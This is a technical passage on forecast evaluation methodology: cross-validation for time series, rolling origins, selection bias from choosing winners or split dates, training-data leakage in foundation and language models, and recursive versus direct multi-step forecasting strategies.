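Testing from rolling origins wastes data, since the company's test gives only 24 one-step errors even if it runs to month 119. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation would divide the 108 rows of the company's regression at random into K parts and hold out each part in turn, so it would score every row.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives the theoretical justification for random splitting with pure autoregressions whose errors are uncorrelated. In monthly sales data, the rows share numbers, because May's sales are the target of one row and an input to the next. This does no harm as long as the unpredictable part of May's sales is unrelated to that of other months. If the model leaves out a lag it needs, the errors in neighbouring months resemble one another. A model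 fitted to April and June then picks up part of May's error, and the cross-validated error comes out too low.

The condition holds when the model contains a more suitable model as a special case, for instance when it has more lags than it needs. Cross-validation can therefore detect a model that is too complex, but it can underestimate the error of one that is too simple. Caceres and Hyndman wrote an R function that checks for this with the Ljung–Box test, which looks for correlation between a model's errors at different dates. If the result is significant, the user should discard the cross-validated errors. In their example, a small neural network fitted to annual lynx numbers from 1821 to 1934 passes the check, with a *p*-value of 0.45, but its root mean squared error varies a lot between the five parts, with a mean of 962 and a standard deviation of 342.

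Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Let μ be the best possible forecast of a month, ε the unpredictable remainder, and μ̃ the forecast from a model fitted without that month's row. The squared cross-validation error is then

$$\varepsilon^2+2(\mu-\tilde\mu)\,\varepsilon+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every model, and the last measures how far the model is from the best forecast. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, which it does for independent rows. But in a time series, an unexpected rise in May changes the inputs of the rows for June and later months. Those rows are in the fitting data, so the fitted coefficients depend on the rise in May, and μ̃ and ε are generally correlated. The resulting bias can differ between models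 and so change which one ranks first.

Lusompa's argument is algebraic and doesn't measure the size of the bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Bergmeir and colleagues found empirically that K-fold cross-validation compared well with a holdout test, so the bias can't have been severe in the cases they tried.

The forecast horizon is the bigger limitation for the company. K-fold cross-validation requires uncorrelated errors, but the errors of twelve-month-ahead forecasts are correlated even if the model is exactly right. The company could use K-fold cross-validation to choose the number of lags in a one-month-ahead model, but not to estimate the error of forecasts a year ahead.

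### Which procedure comes closest to the true error

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven ways of estimating a model's one-step error. They applied each one to the first 70% of a series, refitted the model on that 70%, and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. One of the eleven, which they call repeated holdout, is a rolling-origin test with ten origins at random dates. At each origin they fitted the model to the preceding 60% of the available data and tested it on the next 10%.

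On 62 real series, most of them half-hourly, hourly or daily, repeated holdout came closest to the actual error on average, while cross-validation tended to underestimate it. The ranking depended on whether a series was *stationary*, meaning that its average, variance and correlations over time stay the same. Shuffled cross-validation came first on the 31 stationary series but was one of the worst procedures on the 31 non-stationary series, where the single and repeated holdouts were the best.

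That last finding did not hold when they extended the collection to 174 series. Shuffled cross-validation was then among the worst procedures on the 97 stationary series too. Blocked cross-validation, which holds out unbroken stretches of data instead of scattered points, did best on those series. Repeated holdout again did best on the 77 non-stationary series, and it beat a single holdout in both groups.

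The larger experiment also compared versions of a test that moves through the series block by block. An expanding window estimated the error better than a sliding window or an expanding window with a gap. The ranking of the procedures changed little as the data available for the estimate grew from 100 to 900 points, so the results probably apply to a series as short as the company's, but they cover only one-step forecasts. Most sales series are non-stationary because they have a trend or a changing seasonal pattern, so the company should use rolling origins.

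### Whether the choice changes which model wins

A biased error estimate does little harm if every model's error is off by the same amount. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, asked instead how often changing the test procedure changes which model an evaluator would choose. They used daily measurements of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 425 European stations away from traffic and industry and 365 monitors in the United States.

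At each station they compared three models at horizons of one to seven days. These were persistence (the naive forecast), SARIMA (a classical statistical model built from a series' past values, past errors and seasonal pattern) and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees). Under the "static split", they fitted each model once. Under "rolling origin", they refitted it every month. They scored both procedures on forecasts made at the same times, the start of each month over the last two years of data, so the procedures differ in how the models were fitted, not in the number of origins.

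They counted the choice of model as changed when a different model performed best on at least four of the seven horizons. To see how much of the change was ordinary instability, they moved the refit dates by 15 days in the rolling procedure and the end of the training data by one or three months in the static procedure. They then repeated everything with nine models.

| Share of stations where the chosen model changed | Europe, 3 models | US, 3 models | Europe, 9 models | US, 9 models |
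|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split replaced by rolling origin | 35.3% | 31.5% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Refit dates moved by 15 days | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 27.4% |
| End of static training data moved | 0.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

The European figure of 35.3% has a 95% interval of 22% to 48%, which is wide because neighbouring stations give similar results. The rate was lower at stations that Monahan and da Silva had held in reserve, at 20.3% for 271 more background stations and 23.1% for 520 traffic and industrial ones.

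Many of these changes happen between models that are nearly tied. Each station has only about 24 forecasts at each horizon, and a test of equal accuracy found a significant difference at 83 of the 425 European stations. Rankings changed less at those 83 stations than at the rest. But near-ties can't explain the whole result, because moving the refit dates changed the winner at only about 5% of stations, even though the same models were nearly tied.

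The static split had another handicap, a gap between its training data and the test. Monahan and da Silva used only the first three quarters of the history before the test for training, so at the median European station the training data stopped about 637 days before the test began. The difference between the procedures could therefore have come from old data alone. To check, they reran the European stations with training data that ran right up to the test.

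They reported this check using a score that measures how much the whole ranking changes, from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for a complete reversal. The score fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, so the gap explains little of the difference. They did not give a corresponding figure for the 35.3%. The check also doesn't remove all the ageing, since a model fitted once is still almost two years old by the end of the test.

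When the researchers first moved the refit dates by 15 days, they mistakenly moved the scored forecasts too, and the ranking score was 0.721, nearly as high as for switching procedures. When they scored identical targets, it fell to 0.230. With nine models, scoring different dates changed the winner at 85.9% of stations, against 22.8% with identical targets. With so few origins, testing one model on the first of each month and another on the sixteenth mostly compares dates rather than models.

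On a laptop, the computation took about 15 seconds for the median European station and under two hours for a full pass over the 365 US monitors.

### The single station that prompted the study

Monahan and da Silva were following up *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026), which compared the same three models at one monitoring station in Elche, in south-eastern Spain. With a static split, XGBoost's error was 23% to 30% lower than persistence's at all seven horizons. With rolling origins and monthly refits, XGBoost's error one day ahead was 19% higher than persistence's, and SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon.

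The static test used 2023 and the rolling test used 2020 to 2023, so the extra years could explain the reversal. García Crespi and colleagues also reported SARIMA's scores only for rolling origins, so there is no static ranking of SARIMA against XGBoost to reverse. They estimated SARIMA's parameters once, on the 2017–2019 data, but refitted XGBoost every month.

When Monahan and da Silva reran the Elche analysis on the European Environment Agency's version of the station's records, XGBoost beat persistence by 13% one day ahead. With a stricter filter for incomplete data, XGBoost again did poorly, but SARIMA did not regain its lead. By their ranking score, Elche was among the 10% of European stations least sensitive to the procedure. Rankings changed often across Europe, but a switch from XGBoost to persistence occurred at only 0.9% of stations. Monahan and da Silva describe the original reversal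 at Elche as this kind of switch, although the headline result there was SARIMA overtaking XGBoost.

### How benchmarks space their windows

Public benchmarks that compare models over many series also have to decide how many origins to use. According to *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the large benchmark GIFT-Eval uses at most 20 non-overlapping windows, with a stride equal to the horizon. QuitoBench, which consists of traffic records from the payment platform Alipay, uses a stride of one step.

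Each hourly series in QuitoBench has 552 test points, covering 23 days in July and August 2023. The table shows how many windows fit in that period under each scheme.

| Horizon | Windows with a stride of one hour | Non-overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 505 | 11 |
| 288 hours | 265 | 1 |
| 512 hours | 41 | 1 |

Xue and colleagues say that dense windows substantially stabilise the error estimate for each series, and in one respect dense windows clearly help. With a stride of 48 hours, every window starts at the same time of day, so the one-step forecast is always for the same hour. A stride of one hour averages the one-step error over all 24 hours of the day.

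But the 505 windows overlap, so their results are not independent. At the 512-hour horizon, all 41 windows share 472 hours, which is 92% of each window. Those 41 windows contain 20,992 forecasts of only 552 different hours. Each neural network is also trained once per random seed, before the test period, so any errors from that training affect all the windows. If Alipay's traffic was unusual in those 23 days, that would also affect every window and every series. By the random-walk calculation, moving from non-overlapping to dense windows can add at most about 50% to the information about the longest horizon, however many more forecasts it produces.

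In fev-bench, small datasets get more windows than large ones. Shchur and colleagues set a maximum of 20 when a dataset has under 10 series and a maximum of 10 when it has between 10 and 2,000, and they test anything larger on a single window. This limits computation, but on the largest datasets the result comes from a single stretch of dates.

They average each task's errors over its windows and then resample the 100 tasks, so extra overlapping windows can't make their confidence intervals artificially narrow. The company has only one series, so it can't resample tasks and has to allow for the correlation between neighbouring origins directly.

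## Keeping the holdout unseen

The company's 24 test months give an unbiased estimate of its forecast error only if they had no influence on the forecasts or the design of the test. Evaluators often break this condition unintentionally by trying several methods on the test window and reporting the best one, choosing the split date after seeing results, or testing a pretrained model whose training data covered the test period.

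### Picking the winner on the test window

A method's measured error is its true error plus noise from the particular months in the test. When an evaluator compares many methods and keeps the one with the lowest measured error, noise has probably favoured that method, making its measured error lower than its true error even though every forecast was out of sample.

Suppose the methods are all equally good and their measured errors are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the average gap between the lowest measured error and that method's true error.

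| Methods compared | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner looks better than it is by (standard errors) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

With 24 one-step forecasts, the standard error of the MSE is about 29% of the true MSE. The lowest MSE among ten candidates would therefore be roughly 40% too low (slightly less than 1.54 × 29%, because squared errors are skewed).

Methods tested on the same data face the same surprises, so their errors are rarely independent. If the measured errors have correlation *r*, the bias from picking the winner is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.9, the winner of ten methods looks better than it is by about half a standard error, or 14% of the MSE. That is still more than the 10% difference the company might hope to find between two competent methods.

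Ten settings of one neural network count as ten methods here, and so do the ten versions of a method that an analyst revised nine times after looking at the test error.

Choosing which datasets to report can also make a model look better than it is. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite a study by Roque and colleagues in which 46% of the models could each look like the best available on just four favourable test sets.

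Selection can also favour methods that bet on one outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of questions about 2025 that a forecaster must answer in September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A reckless forecaster who treats one outcome as certain has a good chance of ranking first, ahead of careful forecasters who average over both. If the company tests ten methods on a single year of strong growth, the method that always forecasts strong growth may win for the same reason. The paper recommends several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one lucky guess can't decide every result.

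### Selecting on one window and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose the method on the validation window and to compute the reported error on months that played no part in the choice. For the company, with year-ahead forecasts in mind, the procedure is:

1. Write down the candidates, the error measure, the benchmark and the dates of both windows before running anything.
2. Fit each candidate on months 1 to 72 and forecast months 73 to 96 from rolling origins.
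3. Choose the candidate with the lowest validation error and fix its settings.
4. Refit the chosen method on months 1 to 96.
5. Forecast months 97 to 120 from rolling origins, score the forecasts once, and score the seasonal naive forecast on the same targets.
6. Report the result, whatever it is, and then refit on all 120 months to forecast next year.

The selected model's validation error is biased low because the model was chosen for that error, so its test error will usually be somewhat higher. This doesn't mean that something went wrong with the model.

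The company may re-estimate or retune the model during the test, as long as it planned to do so and uses only data up to each forecast origin. It should not change the method because of a disappointing test error, since months 97 to 120 would then become a validation window and a clean test would require new months of data. If the company wants to compare two methods on the test window, it can name both in advance and report both errors.

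Hansen and Timmermann point to Halbert White's "reality check" (2000) for cases where an evaluator has already scored many methods on the only available test window. It resamples the test period many times to estimate how large a lead the best method would show by luck alone, then compares the actual lead with the resampled ones. It needs the errors of every method tried, so the evaluator has to keep the forecasts from the rejected methods too.

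Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, note that machine-learning practitioners use held-out data to choose settings and network designs as well as to test the result. Their forecasts of unemployment one month ahead keep training, validation and testing in date order but do not account for data revisions. If statisticians correct the figure for March in September, a test that uses the corrected figure gives the model information that nobody had in March. The company has the same problem if it tests on final sales figures, after returns and corrections, but will forecast from provisional ones.

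### Choosing the split after seeing the results

Even with a single model, an evaluator can search for a favorable result by trying several start dates for the test. Hansen and Timmermann worked out how much this distorts a significance test. In their simplest example, a series varies around a constant mean, which may be zero. One method always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the average of the values so far. If the series were the monthly change in the company's sales, the first method would forecast no change and the second a steady trend.

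Let *T* be the number of observations and ρ the share of them used for the first fit. The test statistic is the total squared error of the zero forecast over the test period, minus that of the average, divided by the average's MSE:

$$S(\rho)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=\rho T+1}^{T}\left[y_t^2-(y_t-\bar y_{t-1})^2\right].$$

Here ȳ with subscript *t* − 1 is the average of the values before time *t*. Large values of *S* favour the average. If the true mean is zero, then in a long series *S* has the same distribution as

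$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(Z_1^2-Z_2^2)+\log\rho ,$$

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are independent standard normal variables. The term log ρ is negative, and it is the cost of estimating a mean that was zero all along. An average of *t* observations misses the true mean by σ²/*t* in expected squared error, and adding up 1/*t* over the test period gives log(1/ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the total squared error of the average is therefore 0.22σ² higher than that of the zero forecast, on average.

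The general version compares a small regression with a larger one that contains it plus some extra predictors. For two extra predictors, Hansen and Timmermann found a closed formula for the critical value, the value that *S* must exceed at significance level α:

$$c=2\left[\log\rho-\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\log(2\alpha)\right].$$

The formula assumes that the errors have constant variance, and forecasts several steps ahead need a more complicated version. The table applies the formula to 120 months at the 5% level. Dividing the critical value by the number of test months gives the lead the larger model needs.

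| ρ | Test months | Critical value | Small model's MSE must exceed the large model's by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 1.87 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1.61 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.25 | 10.4% |

These critical values are correct only if the evaluator fixed the split in advance. An evaluator could instead try every split from 10% to 90% of the data and report the one with the smallest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictors were useless. The next table shows how often useless predictors would then pass the test.

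| Extra predictors | Test at the 1% level | Test at the 5% level | Test at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 15% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 17% | 31% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22% | 38% |

Even if the evaluator tries only splits between 80% and 90%, a single useless predictor passes a 5% test more than 10% of the time. For the company, those splits would mean test windows of 12 to 24 months.

The false positives cluster at late splits. With a long test window, moving the start by a few months leaves most of the scored forecasts the same, so the result hardly changes. But moving the start from month 97 to month 109 discards half of a 24-month window, so the result can more easily change by chance.

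For a predictor that really helps, the signal in the test is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the data before the split, so it is three times as strong with a split at 10% as at 90%. In calculations for one extra predictor, power fell steadily as the split moved later. A result that is significant only on a short, late test window is therefore more likely to be luck than one that holds on a long window. This reasoning assumes that the predictor's usefulness doesn't change over time. If a predictor became useful two years ago, only a late split would show it clearly.

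This problem can arise even if no one deliberately searches for a favourable split. If many researchers study the same data and each tries one split, those with favourable results may influence which splits others choose. This partly justifies fixed rules such as "test on the last 20%", because an evaluator who always follows the same rule cannot adjust the split to suit the result.

### A threshold that allows for the search

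Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search by computing a *p*-value at every split in the range, taking the smallest, and comparing it with the smallest *p*-values that useless predictors produce in simulations. They use *p*-values because the centre and spread of *S* differ from one split to the next, so the largest *S* would come disproportionately from certain splits.

For a 5% test over splits from 10% to 90%, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 1.3% with one extra predictor, or 1.1% with two. The paper gives a threshold of 0.1% for three to five, which looks like a misprint. In its simulations, requiring 1% at each split already lowers the overall false positive rate to between 5.3% and 5.5%, so the right threshold should be just under 1%.

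They applied the correction to the dispute over whether stock returns can be predicted. The data were 1,020 monthly returns on the S&P 500 index from 1926 to 2010, and the benchmark forecast was the average of past returns. One predictor was the default spread, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. If the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the *p*-value was consistently below 5% to 10%. If it began after the mid-1970s, there was little evidence of predictability. The smallest *p*-value over all start dates was 3.4%, which the correction raised to more than 10%.

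The dividend yield (dividends over the past year divided by the current price) did better. Its smallest *p*-value was below 0.1%, so the evidence for it holds up after allowing for the search.

For monthly US inflation, they tested whether four summary factors, extracted from 131 economic series, improved on a model with two lags of inflation. The *p*-value was close to 100% for the earliest start dates and fell below 10% for start dates between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve changed its policy. The paper gives the smallest value as 2.3% in one place and 1.8% in another, and neither is significant at the 5% level after the correction. Because the policy change might have changed how inflation behaves, they repeated the analysis on data from 1983 onwards. The smallest *p*-value was then 3.5%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction.

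### Searching over the estimation window

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, independently developed a similar correction. They compute a test statistic for every estimation window from 15% to 85% of the sample and take either the largest or the average. These summaries have different distributions from a single statistic, so they need their own critical values. In a two-sided 5% test of models where neither contains the other, the critical value is 1.96 for a single statistic, 2.75 for the largest, and 1.74 for the average of the absolute values.

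In simulations with 200 observations, searching all window sizes from 30 to 170 without correcting for the search raised a 5% test's false rejection rate to between 17.5% and 25.3%. Trying only five window sizes raised it to more than 13%.

Rossi and Inoue's method covers more cases than Hansen and Timmermann's, which applies to linear regressions where one model contains the other, with an expanding window and squared error. Rossi and Inoue also allow sliding and fixed windows, unrelated models and other measures of loss. But Hansen and Timmermann give exact formulas for the distribution of their statistic and for how power depends on the split, which Rossi and Inoue studied by simulation.

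Rossi and Inoue also worry that an evaluator who tries only one arbitrary window may miss that a model forecasts well for only part of the sample. With a sliding window, the window size also determines how quickly the model drops old data, so searching over sizes is partly a search over models.

Rossi and Inoue's application to exchange rates shows that correcting for a search over window sizes doesn't always weaken the evidence. Economists have long struggled to beat the random walk's forecast. On monthly data from 1973 to 2008, with a single 120-month sliding window, a model using interest-rate differences beat the random walk at the 5% level for Canada and Italy. Testing all window sizes together produced much stronger evidence, mostly from short windows, and they suggest that the relationships change over time. But their critical values don't allow for the additional search across several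 models and many countries.

Neither method fits the company's problem well. Rossi and Inoue's multi-step framework covers direct forecasts but not recursive ones, and their test for unrelated models becomes less reliable beyond one step ahead. Hansen and Timmermann's method requires one model to contain the other, so it can't compare a regression with exponential smoothing. The company can avoid needing either method by fixing month 97 as the start of the test in advance. It can still show results for other start dates if it shows all of them.

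### Models that may have trained on the test period

A time series foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on many different series so that it can forecast a new one without any fitting. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Splitting the data at month 96 controls which data the company uses for fitting, but not which data the developers used for training.

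Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series, from indirect leakage, where it included related series covering the same dates. The company's sales figures are private, so direct leakage is unlikely. But if a model was trained on public retail statistics up to month 120, it may already have learned how the last two Christmas seasons went.

Direct leakage is hard to avoid with public data. Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used for 22 published models and found 401, of which only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. The same data also appears in different collections under different names or scales. For example, one electricity dataset is part of another, with all its values divided by 1,000.

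The overlap between training and test data varies widely between pretrained models. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with 137 datasets and found overlap with 19 datasets for Chronos and 132 for the first version of Moirai. A benchmark made from these datasets would mostly test Chronos on held-out data, but it would test Moirai almost entirely on datasets that overlap its training sources.

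### How much leakage changes a score

The strongest evidence of indirect leakage that Meyer and colleagues report comes from an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid. They trained a model on bus, road and train ridership and tested it on the metro, which was not in the training data. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the bus, road and train data also covered the test period. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the target, so this is close to the largest effect to expect.

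Meyer and colleagues then made the leaked data a smaller share of the training set. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices from around the world, and tested it on the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version trained on 2020 data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that date the two performed almost identically, which suggests that the advantage came from having the crash in the training data.

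Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied direct leakage in Chronos, a released model. They matched daily rainfall records from some US gauges value by value to Chronos's training files, then compared the model's accuracy on these gauges with its accuracy on other gauges from the same network and years. Chronos's forecasts were slightly worse for the matched gauges, though they should have been better if training on a gauge helped. Five models from other families, whose published training data did not include the gauges, also forecast the matched gauges less accurately.

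After allowing for this difference in difficulty, they concluded that any advantage was at most about 5 to 6% of the model's training loss. The study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5% or more. It covered only rainfall and one model family, and both groups already had some indirect leakage because nearby gauges recorded the same storms.

To test how much exposure matters, Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in a training set and continued training six models from four families. Five of the models began to forecast exact copies noticeably better after training on them between 8 and 80 times, but Moirai never did. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of the rain records only about once. TimesFM also improved on series when it had trained only on near-copies or blends of them, so indirect leakage is a greater concern with that model.

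Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its release would be a simpler check, but it can also pick up changes in the data being forecast. Rainfall at the same gauges was easier to forecast from June 2024 onwards, by about twice the gap between the gauges used in training and the others, so a before-and-after comparison would have measured mostly the change in weather.

A control model can help distinguish leakage from a harder test period. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) split a benchmark at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's MASE rose from 0.514 before the cutoff to 0.594 after it, about 15%. The MASE of TimesFM 2.5, whose described training data did not overlap with either period, rose from 0.563 to 0.573, less than 2%. The later period therefore doesn't seem much harder to forecast, so leakage plausibly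 explains most of the increase in Gemini's error.

The error measure also has to be able to show a difference. In Yang and colleagues' data, about 73% of days were dry, and the models' median forecast was zero on most days. A 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had a MASE of 0.6398, exactly the same as forecasting zero every day. An evaluator using only MASE would have found no sign of leakage, however large.

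### The shrinking past for language models

Some forecasters now ask general-purpose language models for the probability of future events. Waiting for the events takes months, so evaluators usually backtest the models on questions whose answers are already known but date from after training. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak.

A stated knowledge cutoff is not a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. (The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October.)

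Search tools can also leak later information, because search engines use newer data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, put the city's virology institute near the top. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. If a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published set of questions, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the answers could be deduced from the date alone.

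The safest rule is to test a model only on events after its release date, provided that nobody later updates the model or its instructions. Evaluators could once also use the months between the training cutoff and the release, perhaps leaving a margin after the cutoff. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so that period is disappearing, which leaves almost no past events for safely testing a new model.

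The same rule applies if the company wants to test a foundation model. Meyer and colleagues recommend that every test observation come after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. The forecast origins have to come later too, because training data up to month 114 includes information that a forecaster at month 108 did not have. If the model came out at the end of month 114, the company has six months of data that the model can't have been trained on, which is not yet enough to score a year-ahead forecast.

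### Forecasts registered before the outcome

Evaluators can rule out leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this continuously for electricity prices, consumption and generation. In each round, the platform gives every participant the latest history of a set of series. Participants have until just before the next observation to submit forecasts, or about 14 minutes for quarter-hourly data. The platform rejects late forecasts and scores the rest once the full horizon of one or three days has passed. It also archives earlier versions of the data, so researchers can check what was known at any moment before later corrections.

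The first published results were still a backtest. They cover 186 series over 2025, with more than 5,000 rounds, and each model entered only from its release date. Models are scored with the Elo system from chess, based on their wins and losses against other models in the rounds they both entered. Amazon's Chronos-2 ranked first with 1289, ahead of TiRex with 1270. The seasonal naive forecast scored 922.

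TiRex had a lower average MASE than Chronos-2, 0.68 against 0.73, but the averages cover different periods because TiRex joined the test at the end of May and Chronos-2 in mid-October. The Elo scores avoid this problem by comparing models only on shared rounds. The platform computes their confidence intervals, roughly 70 to 100 points either side, by shuffling the order of the rounds, so the intervals show how much the order matters but not how much the ranking would change in another year.

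Live testing is also slow when the horizon is long. Day-ahead energy forecasts can be scored every day, but a year-ahead sales forecast takes a year to score, and models change in that time. According to the release dates in *TS-Arena*, TimesFM 2.5 came out about nine months after TimesFM 2.0.

The company can still start its own live test with little work. At the end of each month, it can save the forecasts of every method it is considering, with the date and the data they used. After 24 months it will have 13 year-ahead errors per method, as many as its historical test window gives, and none of the outcomes can have leaked into the forecasts.

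## How recursive and direct forecasts are built, and why their errors differ

Whether a forecaster uses a recursive method, a direct method or a combination of the two determines how many models they must fit, how much data each model gets, and which errors the fitting keeps small.

### What each strategy fits

Suppose the company's forecast origin is month 96 and every model uses the latest 12 months of sales as inputs. Let *xₜ* be the 12 sales figures ending in month *t*. Each training pair consists of *xₜ* and a later month's sales, which the model learns to predict.

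The recursive strategy uses pairs that are one month apart:

1. Fit one model *m* by minimising the sum of $(y_{t+1}-m(x_t))^2$ over the training pairs.
2. Forecast month 97 from months 85 to 96.
3. Drop month 85 from the inputs, add the forecast for month 97 as if it were data, and forecast month 98.
4. Repeat until month 108.

The first training pair uses months 1–12 to predict month 13, and the last uses months 84–95 to predict month 96, for a total of 84 pairs. When the recursive method forecasts month 108, 11 of its 12 inputs are earlier forecasts.

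The direct strategy uses pairs as far apart as the forecast requires:

1. For each horizon *h* from 1 to 12, fit a separate model by minimising the sum of $(y_{t+h}-m_h(x_t))^2$.
2. Forecast month 96 + *h* by applying model *h* to months 85 to 96.

A model that forecasts twelve months ahead has only 73 training pairs. Because the models for neighbouring months are fitted separately, their forecasts can jump from one month to the next in ways that sales would not.

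The multi-output strategy fits one model with twelve outputs, by minimising the squared errors of all twelve together:

$$\sum_t\sum_{h=1}^{12}\left(y_{t+h}-m^{(h)}(x_t)\right)^2 .$$

Each pair now needs a full year of known sales after its inputs, so there are 73 pairs. In an ordinary linear regression each output has its own coefficients, so this sum splits into twelve separate ones and the result is the direct strategy on 73 rows. The multi-output strategy differs from the direct strategy only when the outputs share parameters, as in the hidden layers of a neural network. Ben Taieb and Atiya's *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting* lists it as a strategy for nonlinear models only.

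Block recursion lies between the recursive and multi-output strategies. The forecaster fits one model that predicts *k* months at a time, feeds each block back in as input, and repeats. With three-month blocks, four rounds cover the year. The direct strategy can also use blocks, with four separate models that each predict three months. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) treats the block length as an adjustable parameter. Setting *k* = 1 gives the ordinary recursive or direct strategy, and at *k* = 12 both become the multi-output strategy.

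The rectify strategy, which Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, proposed, corrects a recursive forecast with direct models:

1. Fit a one-step model and use it to make recursive forecasts at all twelve horizons from every past month that has enough data.
2. Subtract these forecasts from the actual sales.
3. For each horizon, fit a direct model that forecasts the leftover error from the same inputs.
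4. Add the predicted error to the recursive forecast.

The recursive forecast is meant to capture most of the movement, so that the direct models have only a small correction to estimate. The correction has to take a different form from the base model, because if both are least-squares regressions on the same 12 months, the correction exactly cancels the recursive part and the sum equals the direct forecast. Ben Taieb and Atiya describe the strategy as a linear recursive model with a nonlinear correction. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014) uses the same combination and builds the correction at each horizon by boosting, which adds many small models one after another.

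| Strategy | Models to fit | Training pairs at month 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 84 |
| Direct | 12 | 84 for one month ahead, falling to 73 for twelve |
| Multi-output | 1, with 12 outputs | 73 |
| Recursion in blocks of three | 1, with 3 outputs | 82 |
| Direct in blocks of three | 4, with 3 outputs each | 82 for the nearest block, 73 for the farthest |
| Rectify | 13 | 84 for the base model, 84 to 73 for the corrections |

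A hybrid strategy fits twelve models, like the direct strategy, but also gives each one the forecasts for the earlier months, so the twelfth model has 23 inputs. Ben Taieb and Atiya note that the forecaster needs some method of dropping inputs, which makes the hybrid slow to fit.

### The parts of the error

Ben Taieb and Atiya split the expected squared error at horizon *h* into three parts:

$$\text{MSE}_h=\text{noise}_h+\text{bias}_h^2+\text{variance}_h .$$

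Noise comes from shocks that nobody could forecast, and it is the same for every strategy. Bias is the gap between the best possible forecast and a strategy's average forecast over many training samples. Variance, or *estimation variance*, measures how much the forecast changes from one training sample to another.

Bias often comes from *misspecification*, meaning that the true process lies outside the class of models the forecaster fits. A model of monthly sales with one lag is misspecified if sales two months ago affect this month's sales directly, not only through last month's.

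Two-step forecasts from a model with one lag are enough to show how the recursive and direct strategies trade bias against variance. In the calculations below, the series has mean zero, the unpredictable shocks have variance 1, and the forecaster fits by least squares on *n* training points. The terms in *n* are first-order approximations that leave out the small-sample bias of the estimated coefficients and treat the month being forecast as independent of the training data.

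### When the model is right

Take a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value is φ times the last one plus a shock, with φ between −1 and 1. Two steps ahead,

$$y_{t+2}=\varphi^2y_t+\varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2},$$

so even a forecaster who knew φ would have an expected squared error of 1 + φ².

The recursive forecaster estimates φ from one-step pairs and squares the estimate to get the two-step coefficient. The estimate of φ has variance (1 − φ²)/*n*. If the estimate is off by a small amount *d*, its square is off by about 2φ*d*, so the two-step coefficient has variance 4φ²(1 − φ²)/*n*. The forecast multiplies this coefficient by the latest value, whose average square is 1/(1 − φ²). Estimation therefore adds 4φ²/*n* to the squared error.

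The direct forecaster regresses each value on the one two steps earlier. The error in this regression contains two shocks, and neighbouring rows share one of them. If the rows were independent, estimation would add (1 + φ²)/*n*. The shared shock adds another 2φ²/*n*. The totals are

$$\text{recursive: }1+\varphi^2+\frac{4\varphi^2}{n},\qquad \text{direct: }1+\varphi^2+\frac{1+3\varphi^2}{n}.$$

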